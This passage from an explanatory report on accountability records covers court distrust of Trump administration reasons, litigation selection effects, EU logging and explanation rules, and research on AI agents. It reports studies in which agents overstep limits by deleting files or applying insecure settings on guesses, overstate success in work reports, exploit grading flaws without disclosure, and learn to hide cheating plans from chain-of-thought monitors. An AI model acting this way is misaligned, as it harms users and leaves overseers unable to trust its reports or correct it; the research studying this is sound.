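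Since September 2025 the online law journal Just Security has kept a running list of cases that cast doubt on this trust during President Trump's second term. The fifth edition, by Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley (2026), in *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)*, appeared on 30 October 2026. The list grew quickly in its first months, as Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) recorded:

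| Type of case | 15 September 2025 | 15 October 2025 | 20 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns that officials disobeyed a court order | 16 | 20 | 26 |
| Distrust of the government's information or statements | over 35 | over 40 | over 60 |
| Findings that an agency acted arbitrarily and capriciously | 52 | 58 | 68 |

By March 2026, Just Security had identified 90 cases of judicial distrust.

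That category is the most closely related to honesty. It includes false sworn statements, misleading summaries of research, and reasons that judges found to be pretexts. One judge called the administrative record the government had submitted "a sham" that frustrated review. A court can find an action arbitrary even if the agency was not dishonest, since an agency can sincerely believe a bad explanation or forget to give one.

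The researchers include only conduct that came to a court's attention and leave out some judicial criticism, such as complaints about decisions to prosecute. They also argue openly that the administration has forfeited the full benefit of the presumption. The list's totals are hard to interpret. One lawsuit can appear in more than one category, so the columns cannot be added up. Some entries rest on preliminary rulings or remarks at a hearing, and higher courts have overturned some of the rulings. In one case, an appeals panel vacated a finding of probable cause for criminal contempt, though that did not end the trial judge's inquiry.

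Challengers can often choose where to sue, and they prefer courts they expect to be sympathetic. Even so, judges appointed by Republican presidents account for 21 of the 68 entries on arbitrary action in the November 2025 edition, including six by Royce Lamberth, a Reagan appointee. Disagreement between one party's judges and the other party's President therefore does not fully explain the list.

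The larger limitation is that a list of failures does not give a failure rate. *Milestone Crossed* (Goodman, 2026) reports 1,000 cases filed against the administration's policies by 19 November 2026. Dividing the earlier counts by 1,000 would be misleading, because many of these cases were filed after those counts were made and many never reached the question of whether a reason was true. The researchers also did not apply the same method to earlier administrations.

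The Associated Press came closer to measuring a rate for one type of misconduct, violating court orders. Its review, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (2026), found that judges had ruled the administration in violation of an order in at least 31 lawsuits during its first 15 months. That was about one in eight of the lawsuits in which courts had at least temporarily blocked its actions. Legal scholars and former judges could recall at most a few violations in the full term of any other recent administration, but memory is a weaker basis for comparison than a count.

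In a separate review for ProPublica, *Federal Judges Chastise Trump’s Justice Department for “Unlawful,” “Unethical” and “Unseemly” Conduct*, McSwane, Rebala and Astudillo (2026) found more than 40 cases in which judges mentioned the presumption while criticising government lawyers. The Justice Department replied that it stood behind its lawyers' professionalism and good faith.

These cases show that a legal duty to give reasons does not by itself make officials truthful. A later fall in the number of cases would not necessarily mean that the government's reasons had improved. Several of the listed cases concern Temporary Protected Status, and after *Mullin v. Doe* courts can no longer hear most challenges to those decisions, so similar cases would stop appearing on the list.

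### How employees treat records kept for accountability

Courts see a record only after somebody has written it. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems what happens inside organisations that must keep such records. They recruited participants from 21 countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Most participants had five years' experience or less, and most worked in business, so the survey is only indirect evidence about government officials.

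Of the 100 participants, 58 said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the change positive. One said that employees had become more serious about documenting what was relevant. But 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described people mass-changing information to meet their performance targets, then reversing the changes after the audit.

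*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) overstates the survey by implying that some participants described colleagues falsifying records. Chappidi and colleagues list falsification among the things employees might do, along with adjusting the timing of entries or interpreting events favourably, but they do not count how often it happens. The participant who described the audit comes closest to reporting falsification. The 23 reports of resistance also include milder behaviour, such as avoiding a system because it was hard to use. Participants may also have been reluctant to describe serious misconduct at their own workplace.

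The audit story is still worth taking seriously because of how the trick worked. The information was correct by the organisation's standards on the day somebody checked it, so an auditor would have needed to see earlier versions to notice the changes.

### What lawsuits leave out

Most of the evidence about court review comes from lawsuits, but agencies prepare for review even when nobody sues. Suppose an agency writes 100 rules, and 30 of them would have serious gaps in their reasoning if nobody could sue. Because the agency expects lawsuits, its lawyers find and fix the gaps in 25 of these rules, leaving five flawed. Opponents sue over four of the flawed rules and six sound ones, and the court correctly strikes down the four flawed ones.

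A researcher who studies the ten lawsuits will find that the agency failed 40% of the time, even though only 5% of its rules were flawed. She will also credit the court with correcting four rules and miss the 25 that the agency fixed before anyone sued. Studying only litigated cases can understate both how well agencies perform and how useful the duty to give reasons is.

A change in the law may be just as hard to detect. If courts became stricter, the agency would repair more rules, but opponents would bring weaker cases that they would previously have lost, so the agency might still lose 40% of its lawsuits. Stiglitz (2026), in *Deference Realities*, used a theoretical model to work out what can be inferred from agencies' success rates despite such problems, then compared periods in which courts applied different deference rules. He found no consistent association between those rules and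 how often agencies won. The deference rules may matter less than lawyers think, or agencies and challengers may have adapted to them.

The example assumes that opponents find and challenge most of the bad rules. This is plausible for a major pollution rule, which companies and campaigners will read closely, but much less so for individual decisions. Walker (2023) reports that immigration courts completed about 275,000 cases in 2019, while federal appeals courts review only about 5,000 petitions from such decisions, less than 2%. Many people who lose have neither the money nor the time to appeal, so the remaining decisions were not necessarily well reasoned, and lawsuits could understate the number of failures.

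Studies of comments can miss effects in a similar way. If officials expect an objection and deal with it in the proposal, the final rule will not change, and a researcher will conclude that comments had no effect. The rules in the GAO's sample that skipped the proposal stage partly avoid this problem, because their drafters did not have to face public objections before the rules took effect. When the agencies later responded to comments on these rules, they often changed the rules. The agencies chose which comments to answer, so the comparison is far from perfect, but it suggests that outsiders had noticed problems the officials had missed.

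## Experiments on how AI models fill gaps and explain themselves

Researchers can give an AI model the same task hundreds of times, change one phrase in the instructions, and see whether its behaviour changes. No administrative agency would allow itself to be tested this way. Researchers have used these experiments to study what AI agents do when their instructions have gaps, and whether the reasons a model writes down are the ones that led to its choice.

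### Silent assumptions

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, tested agents that operate a desktop computer by reading the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. The researchers were looking for "blind goal-directedness", a tendency to pursue a goal regardless of safety, feasibility or context. Of their 90 tasks, 30 were ambiguous or omitted information the agent needed. In one, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often chose one by its name without reading it, and it deleted all the files. An agent filling in a tax form assumed that the user had a particular citizenship and a disability, because this lowered the tax. Other agents invented email addresses or the amount of money to transfer.

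On average, nine models showed blind goal-directedness on these 30 tasks 74.0% of the time and completed the unwanted action 42.6% of the time. Rates of blind goal-directedness ranged from 56.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to 90.0% for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers refined the tasks in trial runs until they reliably produced the behaviour, so these rates don't estimate how often agents guess in ordinary use. An AI model scored the runs. It agreed with human judges 93.75% of the time, but the judges checked only 48 runs, all by the same agent. Newer models may show the behaviour less often.

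Instructions to pause and reflect before each step helped. Across all 90 tasks, they reduced the rate from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4% to 44.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

Some agents described the danger and went ahead anyway. In one task, the user asked an agent to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that this was insecure, recommended a safer setting, and added what to do "if you still want to proceed". It then applied the insecure setting without waiting for an answer, so the user had no chance to act on the accurate warning.

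### When agents ask

An agent that notices a gap can ask about it. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks that models could usually make good progress on, and let agents ask a simulated user questions. Agents asked at least one question in anywhere from 0% of runs (Gemini 3 Flash on software repairs) to 97% (GPT-5.2 on tasks using several tools). Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of runs on the tool tasks but only 11% on software repairs.

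Asking for missing details often helped. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% of the incomplete tool tasks at least once in three attempts without asking, and 78% when it could ask. It had solved all of them with complete instructions. But a low rate of asking is not always a fault, because in about a third of the software tasks agents could reliably work out the missing detail themselves.

The description of the user also affected how often agents asked questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs when the instructions said the user was waiting to answer them, but only 124 when they described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. It also gained less from asking in the second case. A principal can therefore discourage questions without meaning to leave the agent more discretion.

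Pu and colleagues also found that vague wording could be more dangerous than omitting a detail. Agents often made a confident wrong assumption when a phrase such as "the file" replaced a file's name, but were sometimes more likely to notice that something was missing when the name was removed entirely. This is discouraging for broad mandates, which usually contain a vague phrase such as "without hurting the service" rather than an obvious gap.

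In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask more questions when a mistake could do more damage. They used 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old versions of software or restarting a service. They rewrote each instruction in 32 ways, changing how clearly it described the action and its target, and whether a mistake would affect a system that others relied on. The agents worked without anyone approving individual actions.

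Between 1.7% and 44.5% of runs ended in a question, depending on the agent. Agents asked more often when the target was unclear, but potential damage had almost no effect on whether they acted. They went ahead in 65.5% of runs where a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% where it would spread. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, such as which of four branches to delete, whereas the danger of an action doesn't point to any particular missing fact.

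When agents acted on instructions that fully identified the target, 67.9% of their actions were correct and stayed within bounds. With the vaguest targets this fell to 8.6%. Overall, the agents hit a wrong target or did more than they should in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. (The paper's abstract gives these as shares of all runs, but the figures for all runs are 27.0% to 46.3%.)

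Whether an agent asks for clarification can depend as much on the software around the model as on the model itself. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined five models with four "harnesses", the programs that connect a model to its tools and manage the information it receives. Over 20,160 runs, agents using one harness asked for clarification in an average of 26.6% of incomplete tasks, compared with averages of 8.5% to 10.7% for the other three. An organisation that wants its agents to ask may therefore need to choose its harness as carefully as its model.

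Huang and colleagues also compared missing goals with missing constraints. Agents that lacked a goal often stopped, completing only 13.8% of tasks, while those that lacked a constraint carried on and completed 77.5%, about the same as with full instructions. None of the completed tasks respected the omitted constraint, but this overstates the agents' failure because the scoring held them to limits they may never have received. Unclear constraints are a fairer test, and only 46.6% of those runs stayed within the limits.

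Agents rarely asked about constraints. The researchers estimated that if every agent that asked a question had received full instructions, the success rate would have risen by about 24 percentage points for tasks with missing goals, but by only about 3 for tasks with missing or unclear constraints. An agent that doesn't know what to produce has to deal with that gap before it can continue. But the agent cutting the cloud bill had a clear target of $10,000, and could reach it without deciding whether disk copies were part of the service.

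Telling a model to ask more questions does not necessarily produce good ones. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models they prompted to ask either questioned every request or asked something too vague to recover the missing information. They got better results by rewarding a model in training for questions whose answers made the correct response more likely. But they tested the trained model on looking up and answering questions, where a mistake does much less harm than deleting a file.

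An agent can also act on an assumption and state it, which interrupts nobody and lets people check the assumption afterward. These experiments show little about how often agents do this. For example, Ji and colleagues classified an agent's final message only if the agent had not acted, so they counted an agent that guessed and said so the same as one that guessed silently. The difference matters once the code is written. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026), a set of practices for writing instructions to coding agents, notes that it is then hard to tell which assumptions came from the developer.

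### Discretion during training

How a model fills gaps depends partly on earlier choices by people who also had loose instructions. Developers often train a model by asking annotators which of two responses is better. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares the annotators' freedom with a judge's discretion and tries to measure it in two public datasets of such choices.

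Researchers took 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide which of two responses each principle favoured. In 15% to 20% of pairs the principles conflicted, so an annotator had to put one ahead of another. When every principle that favoured a response favoured the same one, human annotators still chose the other response 28.9% of the time in one dataset and 14.4% in a second.

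Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which may be unfair to the annotators. The 21 principles came from a different project, so the annotators were not trying to follow them, and GPT-4o may have misread some of the responses. GPT-4o's own choices departed from the principles less than 1% of the time, but only because the study judged those choices by GPT-4o's readings of the principles.

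The datasets record which response an annotator preferred but not why, so an annotator who saw a good reason for an exception looks the same as one who was careless. Buyl and colleagues therefore want future datasets to document these choices and the reasons for them. They also found that models trained to predict the annotators' choices ranked the principles in a fairly similar order to the annotators', but chatbots trained using those models often did not. So even well-documented human reasons might not explain what the finished chatbot does.

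### Testing reasons with a planted hint

Models can account for their choices in three ways that are easy to confuse:

- A chain of thought is text that a model writes before it answers or acts. It can help to produce the answer, much as working on paper helps a student.
- A later explanation is what the model writes when someone asks why it did something. It cannot have helped to produce the choice, which already exists.
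- A trained self-report also comes afterwards, but its developers have specifically trained the model to report accurately on what it did.

Researchers have mostly tested the chain of thought. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option more often than chance would explain, the hint probably caused the switches. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. If a model switches on 200 of 1,000 questions and mentions the hint in 50 of those 200 cases, its disclosure rate is 25%. The rate excludes the other 800 questions.

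Turpin and colleagues used an early form of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions. This and similar tricks lowered their accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. In another example, a model biased toward answering "implausible" was asked whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. It wrote that the phrase probably came from American football. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the bias.

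Those models produced a chain of thought because the prompt asked for one, but developers now train "reasoning models" to work through problems at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested whether these models give more complete accounts, using six kinds of hint, including a remark that a professor favoured an answer and an answer hidden in the question's formatting. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The accounts that omitted the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it.

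The Anthropic researchers also trained models in settings where they could earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The models learned to use the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. With more training on hard problems, models disclosed ordinary hints more often at first, but the improvement soon stopped.

Newer results are higher but depend heavily on the scoring method. *Lie to Me* (2026) applied the hint test to 12 reasoning models and found disclosure rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The average was 69.7% when a Claude Sonnet model judged the accounts and 82.6% with a two-stage scoring method. One version of the OLMo model scored higher than a smaller one with the Sonnet judge (81.0% to 56.9%) but lower with the two-stage method (71.9% to 80.2%).

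*Lie to Me* also reported a disclosure rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Anthropic's figure for the same model. Disclosure rates depend on the hints used and how a judge scores the responses. Both differed between the studies, so the higher numbers don't prove that newer models are more open about using hints.

The type of hint also matters because a model can use a simple one without writing anything about it. Copying option C takes no intermediate steps. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment with clues that took several steps to decode. When a model had to work through a clue in writing to use it, its reasoning nearly always showed that it had done so. This suggests that a chain of thought is most informative about choices too complicated to make without it. The agent that deletes old disk copies may not need to write anything down to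 prefer an easy saving over a difficult one.

### Explanations after the fact

A model asked to explain an earlier choice may describe the usual way of reaching such an answer instead of the way it used. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens. Like the stocking shoppers' explanations of their choices, the model's account was plausible but wrong.

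Agents also report on their work without being asked. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 such reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and checked them against records of what the agents had done. The records contradicted or did not support at least one claim in 37.24% of the reports. One such claim was enough to count a long report, so this figure is not the share of claims that were false.

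Yang and colleagues separately examined 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user challenged them. The agent had overstated its success in 69.3% of these. One agent reported that its repair would make sure certain database tables existed, but its code skipped every instruction to create them. The user found out only after restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

Other people can check these reports because they mostly describe what an agent did rather than why. A checking program that compared reports with the preceding records scored 93% against the researchers' labels, on a measure that counts both missed problems and false alarms. There is no comparable record of an agent's reasons. Someone reading the log can confirm that the cloud agent looked up when a disk copy was last opened and that it deleted the copy, but not whether the date affected the decision.

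### Confessions

*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025) describes an attempt by OpenAI to train a model to report its own failings. After GPT-5 Thinking answered a request, the researchers asked it for a separate report, called a confession. The report listed the instructions the answer should have followed, assessed whether it had done so, and noted anything uncertain. A grader rewarded the report only for honesty, and admitting a fault did not lower the reward for the original answer. The model therefore had nothing to gain in training from hiding a fault, as long as admitting it was easier than inventing a convincing cover story.

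Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of all cases, including those in which it behaved well. The share of violations it failed to admit would be about 9% if it broke instructions in half the cases and 44% if it broke them in a tenth. OpenAI found that many failures to confess came from the model not recognising that it had done anything wrong.

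A confession can reveal that an agent broke a rule or took a shortcut, because the grader can compare it with the instructions and the answer. Confessions also cover uncertainty, so when instructions leave a gap, a model might report that it was unsure whether disk copies belonged to the service. But an agent that assumed from the start that the copies were waste would have no doubt to report, and a grader with the same assumption would not notice the omission. Rewarding honesty about rule-breaking also doesn't show that the model can identify what caused a permissible choice.

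### Whether the reasoning stays readable

A chain of thought can be useful to a supervisor even if it leaves things out. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. They reported that a second model caught more of this cheating when it read the first model's reasoning than when it saw only the first model's actions. The reasoning often included an explicit plan to cheat.

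They then penalised the first model during training whenever its reasoning revealed such a plan. It kept cheating but learned to stop writing about it. This is the main argument against training on the reasoning text, because changing what the model writes may be an easier way to avoid the penalty than changing what it does. A company that graded its agents on how acceptable their reasons sounded could create the same pressure without intending to deceive anyone. OpenAI's confessions reduce the problem by rewarding the report and the answer separately, though the model could still learn to produce convincing reports if the grader is easy to fool.

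*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 paper by more than 40 researchers from several companies and institutions, describes readable reasoning as a valuable but fragile opportunity to monitor AI models. Training might shorten the reasoning or make it harder to understand even if nobody penalises its content, and future models might do more of their reasoning without words. The paper urges developers to keep measuring how much a monitor can learn from a model's written reasoning.

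*Monitoring Monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) defined monitorability as how well someone can predict facts about a model's behaviour from its reasoning. It found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and that the kind of training then in use did not seem to reduce monitorability much. In September 2026, however, OpenAI stated that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model.

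A decrease can occur even if a model has not begun to hide its reasons, because a model that solves a problem in fewer written steps leaves less for a monitor to read. The practical effect on a supervisor is much the same, though, and a company that relied on its agents' reasoning for accountability could lose some of that protection with a routine upgrade.

### Choices with no planted hint

In hint experiments, researchers know one cause of the answer because they inserted the hint and can see that the answer changes with it. When an agent makes an ordinary judgement call, nobody knows the cause in advance, so there is no known cause to look for in its account. The cloud agent might have written that it deleted the old copies because nobody had opened them for a year. It might also have picked them because they came first in a list of costs, and nobody reading the record would think to check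 the order of the list.

The tests also cannot show that an account is complete. A model that mentions the hint may have left out something else that mattered just as much. A model may also omit a hint because the hint only confirmed an answer it already leaned towards, but the researchers will still count this as a failure to disclose if the answer changed. The disclosure rate on exam questions with planted hints is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent gives the reason that determined a choice about money or risk.

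In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues tested models under more ordinary conditions, without planted hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger or later than another, then separately asked the reverse. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The contradiction rate ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Because these questions had correct answers, a contradiction proved that at least one answer was wrong. By contrast, an agent that keeps the disk copies in one run and deletes them in another may have made a defensible choice both times.

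A firm can test an agent's stated reason by changing the fact it refers to. If the agent says it deleted the copies because nobody had opened them for a year, the firm can run the task again in a test system where someone opened them last week. If the agent still deletes them, the date was probably not decisive. The firm can also reorder the list of costs and see whether the choice changes. Liu and Li detected bias in Chinese judges in a similar way, but rerunning an agent is far cheaper than recruiting judges.

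Such reruns also have limits. A model's choices can vary even when nothing has changed, so the firm would need many runs to detect the effect of a change. If an agent has two reasons that are each sufficient, removing one won't change its choice, even if the agent was right to cite it. Each rerun also tests only a factor that someone already suspects.

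## Rules and formats for recording automated decisions

To rerun an agent's decision with one fact changed, a firm needs to know the agent's instructions and what the agent did the first time. EU law will soon require some automated systems to store part of this information, and already requires some companies to explain individual decisions.

### Event logs under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of them by use, such as hiring, education, migration and access to essential services. Article 12 requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events", according to *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), a paper on logging AI agents' actions. Article 19 requires keeping the logs for at least six months.

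These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety legislation covers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas (2026), explains that a company that has lawfully put a type of system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling it under the old conditions until it changes the design significantly.

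An agent that trims a firm's cloud bill would probably fall outside these rules altogether, because Annex III does not include cutting server costs.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles people to an explanation from an organisation that uses the output of an Annex III system to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". For example, a rejected job applicant might learn that software had ranked her 60th and that the recruiter had read only the top 20 applications.

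That wording does not require the organisation to write down its reasons when it decides. The organisation could wait to compose them until the applicant asks, a practice that US courts distrust in agencies.

The right's current effect is also uncertain. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable, which does not list Article 86 among the exceptions to the Act's general starting date, so the right seems to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules defining high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. Until then, a company could argue that none of its systems are high-risk and that the right therefore does not cover them.

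### Statements of reasons for removed content

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 is more specific. When a company that hosts other people's content removes a post or suspends an account, Article 17 requires it to send the user a "clear and specific statement of reasons". As Brandes summarises the article, the statement must cover:

- what the company restricted, and where relevant in which countries and for how long
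- the facts it relied on
- whether it used automated means
- the law or contract term it applied, and why the content falls under it
- how the user can seek redress

Online platforms also send their statements, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. The database listed about 4.7 billion statements on 16 November 2026. Staff could not have written that many individually, so most presumably come from templates or software.

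### Why a log is not a reason

An event log records what happened and when, such as the cloud agent's deletion of a disk copy. A statement of reasons would add that the agent did not count unused copies as part of "the service". The manager would want to dispute that interpretation, but the log could be accurate and complete without including it.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026), a conceptual paper, observes that many logging systems store enough to replay a decision but too little to judge whether it was a good one. In the paper's example, a payment gets a fraud score of 0.72, below the 0.75 threshold for a human check, so it goes through and later turns out to be fraudulent. A log of the score and the outcome lets an investigator confirm that the software worked as designed. To judge the decision, she also needs to know whether 0.75, which somebody chose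 long before the payment arrived, was a sensible threshold for that type of payment.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes that companies keep both kinds of record. An "activity journal" would contain an agent's actions and the tools it used, and a "decision journal" would contain its reasoning, its sources and the policies that applied. The two overlap in the paper's example, where the activity log of an agent that writes emails to customers includes a reason for one step. The agent stopped for human approval because its policy required approval once it had drafted an email. This explains why the agent stopped but not why the email said what it did, which would interest a customer more. The log is an illustration, and the paper does not test whether the journals help anyone.

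### What developers tell their models to do

These laws do not cover what an agent should do when it notices a gap in its instructions, but developers have written their own guidance. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, direct a model to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. Unless a mistake would be too harmful or the task is too unclear, the model should usually make an attempt, state its assumptions where feasible, and invite the user to correct them.

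Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks that Claude carries out with little supervision. Claude should therefore look for ways to keep working, for instance by posing a question and continuing in the meantime, or by making its choices clear and easy to reverse. It should be especially cautious before destructive actions, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. The constitution also says that Claude's written reasoning should reflect the reasoning that actually drives its behaviour.

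Under either document, an agent should be reluctant to delete disk copies on a guess, because deleting the only backup is much harder to undo than moving a server to a smaller size. However, both documents describe intended behaviour, and in the maintenance tests by Ji and colleagues, the damage a mistake could do hardly affected whether agents went ahead. The guidance also mainly covers what a model tells the person it is working for, and does not set out a record that somebody else could review a year later.

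### What users want to know

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, studied what people need an agent to tell them while they are working with it. They first gave eight people an experimental agent for Microsoft Excel that paused after each step and described in plain language what it had done. The participants liked the descriptions but often could not tell from them why the agent had acted as it did. One complained that when there had been several options, the agent did not explain "why it chose that option". Three wanted to ask follow-up questions, and four said the formulas behind the new values were too hard to see.

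That complaint comes from one person, but it is about information that neither a log nor a simple description provides. "I filled the missing prices with the average" describes a step accurately, but to decide whether to accept it, a user may need to know that the agent could have left those rows out instead, and why it didn't.

The researchers then built a fuller version, Pista. It showed the formulas, answered questions, and let users change one step and compare the results. Before starting, it also listed decisions the user might want to make, such as how to handle missing values. Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, used both Pista and a version without these features. With Pista, they gave fuller accounts of what the agent had done and why, averaging 4.4 relevant points compared with 2.9. They also found slightly more problems per session (2.1 versus 1.8), but completed about the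 same share of the work (53% versus 50%).

The simpler version lacked all the features at once, so the study cannot show how much the explanations contributed. Only ten of the 16 participants used the explanations, and nine used the list of decisions. One participant reported trusting Pista more and so feeling less need to check its work thoroughly, which is reasonable only if the explanations are reliable.

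### Reviewing the whole process

Users of a spreadsheet agent can question it about each step, but someone who loses a benefit because of an automated decision can usually question it only much later. The cause may be a choice people made before the system existed. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) therefore argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that organisations should keep records of the whole process. They call this reviewability and base it on English administrative law, in which courts mostly examine how an official reached a decision. They do not propose that private companies meet the legal standards for public bodies.

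Their framework divides the process into four stages with twelve steps:

| Stage | Steps that need records |
|---|---|
| Commissioning | Procurement, problem definition, impact assessment |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure |

Some of the most important gap-filling happens in the first two stages. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of software that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software rated Black defendants medium or high risk at more than twice the rate of white defendants. Its developers replied that it was fair because Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. It is mathematically impossible to satisfy both ideas of fairness in such a case. If a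 court had asked only for a "fair" system, the developers would have had to choose between them, and no one could tell which they chose from the record of an individual defendant's score.

If an organisation recorded everything, a reviewer would struggle to find what mattered, and the records could endanger people's privacy. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the organisation first work out who is likely to demand an account, then keep information that is accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to that audience. It should record what staff and software actually do, because practice often departs from the written procedure. They also describe "unwitting opacity", in which people fail to keep a record because they don't realise anyone will need it.

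In the cloud example, a reviewer might find that the main mistake was made when the work was commissioned. The manager's instruction and any discussion of it would show whether anyone had considered backups before giving an agent permission to delete them. The agent's statement of reasons would probably not mention whether anyone had, because the agent saw only the instruction.

### Ten questions for a decision record

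Cobbe and colleagues left the format of the records to later work, and Brandes, an independent researcher, has proposed a format for individual decisions. He calls a record "sufficient" if it is true and if a reader, using only the record and the items it cites, can explain the outcome, see how far to rely on it, work through the decision again (or see why that is impossible), and challenge it.

He derives ten questions from these uses by imagining a record with one answer missing and asking what a reader could no longer do. For example, in one of his invented records, a company may publish an unaltered photograph on one web page, in three countries, for six months. If the record did not also state what the approval doesn't cover, a colleague might read "released" as permission to use the picture in paid advertising.

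The most useful question for studying broad mandates is why the matter was not already settled. For the disk copies, a good answer would be that "without hurting the service" does not specify whether backups count. An agent can give this answer only if it has noticed the gap, and the experiments on silent assumptions suggest that it often won't. Brandes thinks an ordinary event log is enough when the matter was already settled, so the agent would not have to justify shrinking every idle server.

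He then applied the questions to the format of the Digital Services Act database and to 25 real statements, each from a different platform:

| Question | Can the database format answer it? | Real statements answering fully / partly / not at all |
|---|---|---|
| What did someone assert, and who? | Partly | 7 / 18 / 0 |
| Why was it not already settled? | No | 0 / 1 / 24 |
| What material did the decision rest on? | Yes | 7 / 18 / 0 |
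| Who or what decided? | Yes | 25 / 0 / 0 |
| Which rule applied, and how? | Yes | 7 / 18 / 0 |
| What was the outcome, where and for how long? | Yes | 25 / 0 / 0 |
| What does the outcome not establish? | Partly | 0 / 5 / 20 |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | No | 1 / 0 / 24 |
| Can someone work through it again? | No | 0 / 0 / 25 |
| How can someone challenge it? | No | 0 / 0 / 25 |

The format has room for full answers to four questions and partial answers to two, but none for the other four. The information about redress in the last row is missing only from the public copy, because Article 17 requires the company to give it to the user. Brandes did not examine the notices that users received.

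The real statements often explained less than the format allowed. The format has a field for why the content broke the rule, but 18 of the 25 statements had no text explaining this. Most of the 18 repeated the rule or category, or described the process. One platform had filled the required field for facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". An agency that gave a court such a statement would probably lose because it hadn't explained its decision, but the database accepted it.

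These results are tentative. Brandes wrote the questions himself and had already seen the database format. He changed three of his grades for the format; under the original grades, only two questions would have counted as fully answered, three as partly answered and five as unanswered. A language model graded the 25 statements and he checked its grades, but no second person graded them independently. Under a stricter reading of his grading rules, only one statement, not seven, fully explained how the rule applied. All but two of the statements came from a single day. He has not tested whether people given a sufficient record can understand or challenge a decision better.

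### What checking a record can establish

Brandes also separates four properties that people easily confuse:

- Conformance means that the record has the required parts and they are consistent with each other. Software can check this.
- Adequacy means that the answers are specific enough to use, which takes a reader to judge.
- Fidelity means that the record is true, which nobody can establish from the record alone.
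- Merits concern whether the decision was right. A sufficient record can describe a wrong decision.

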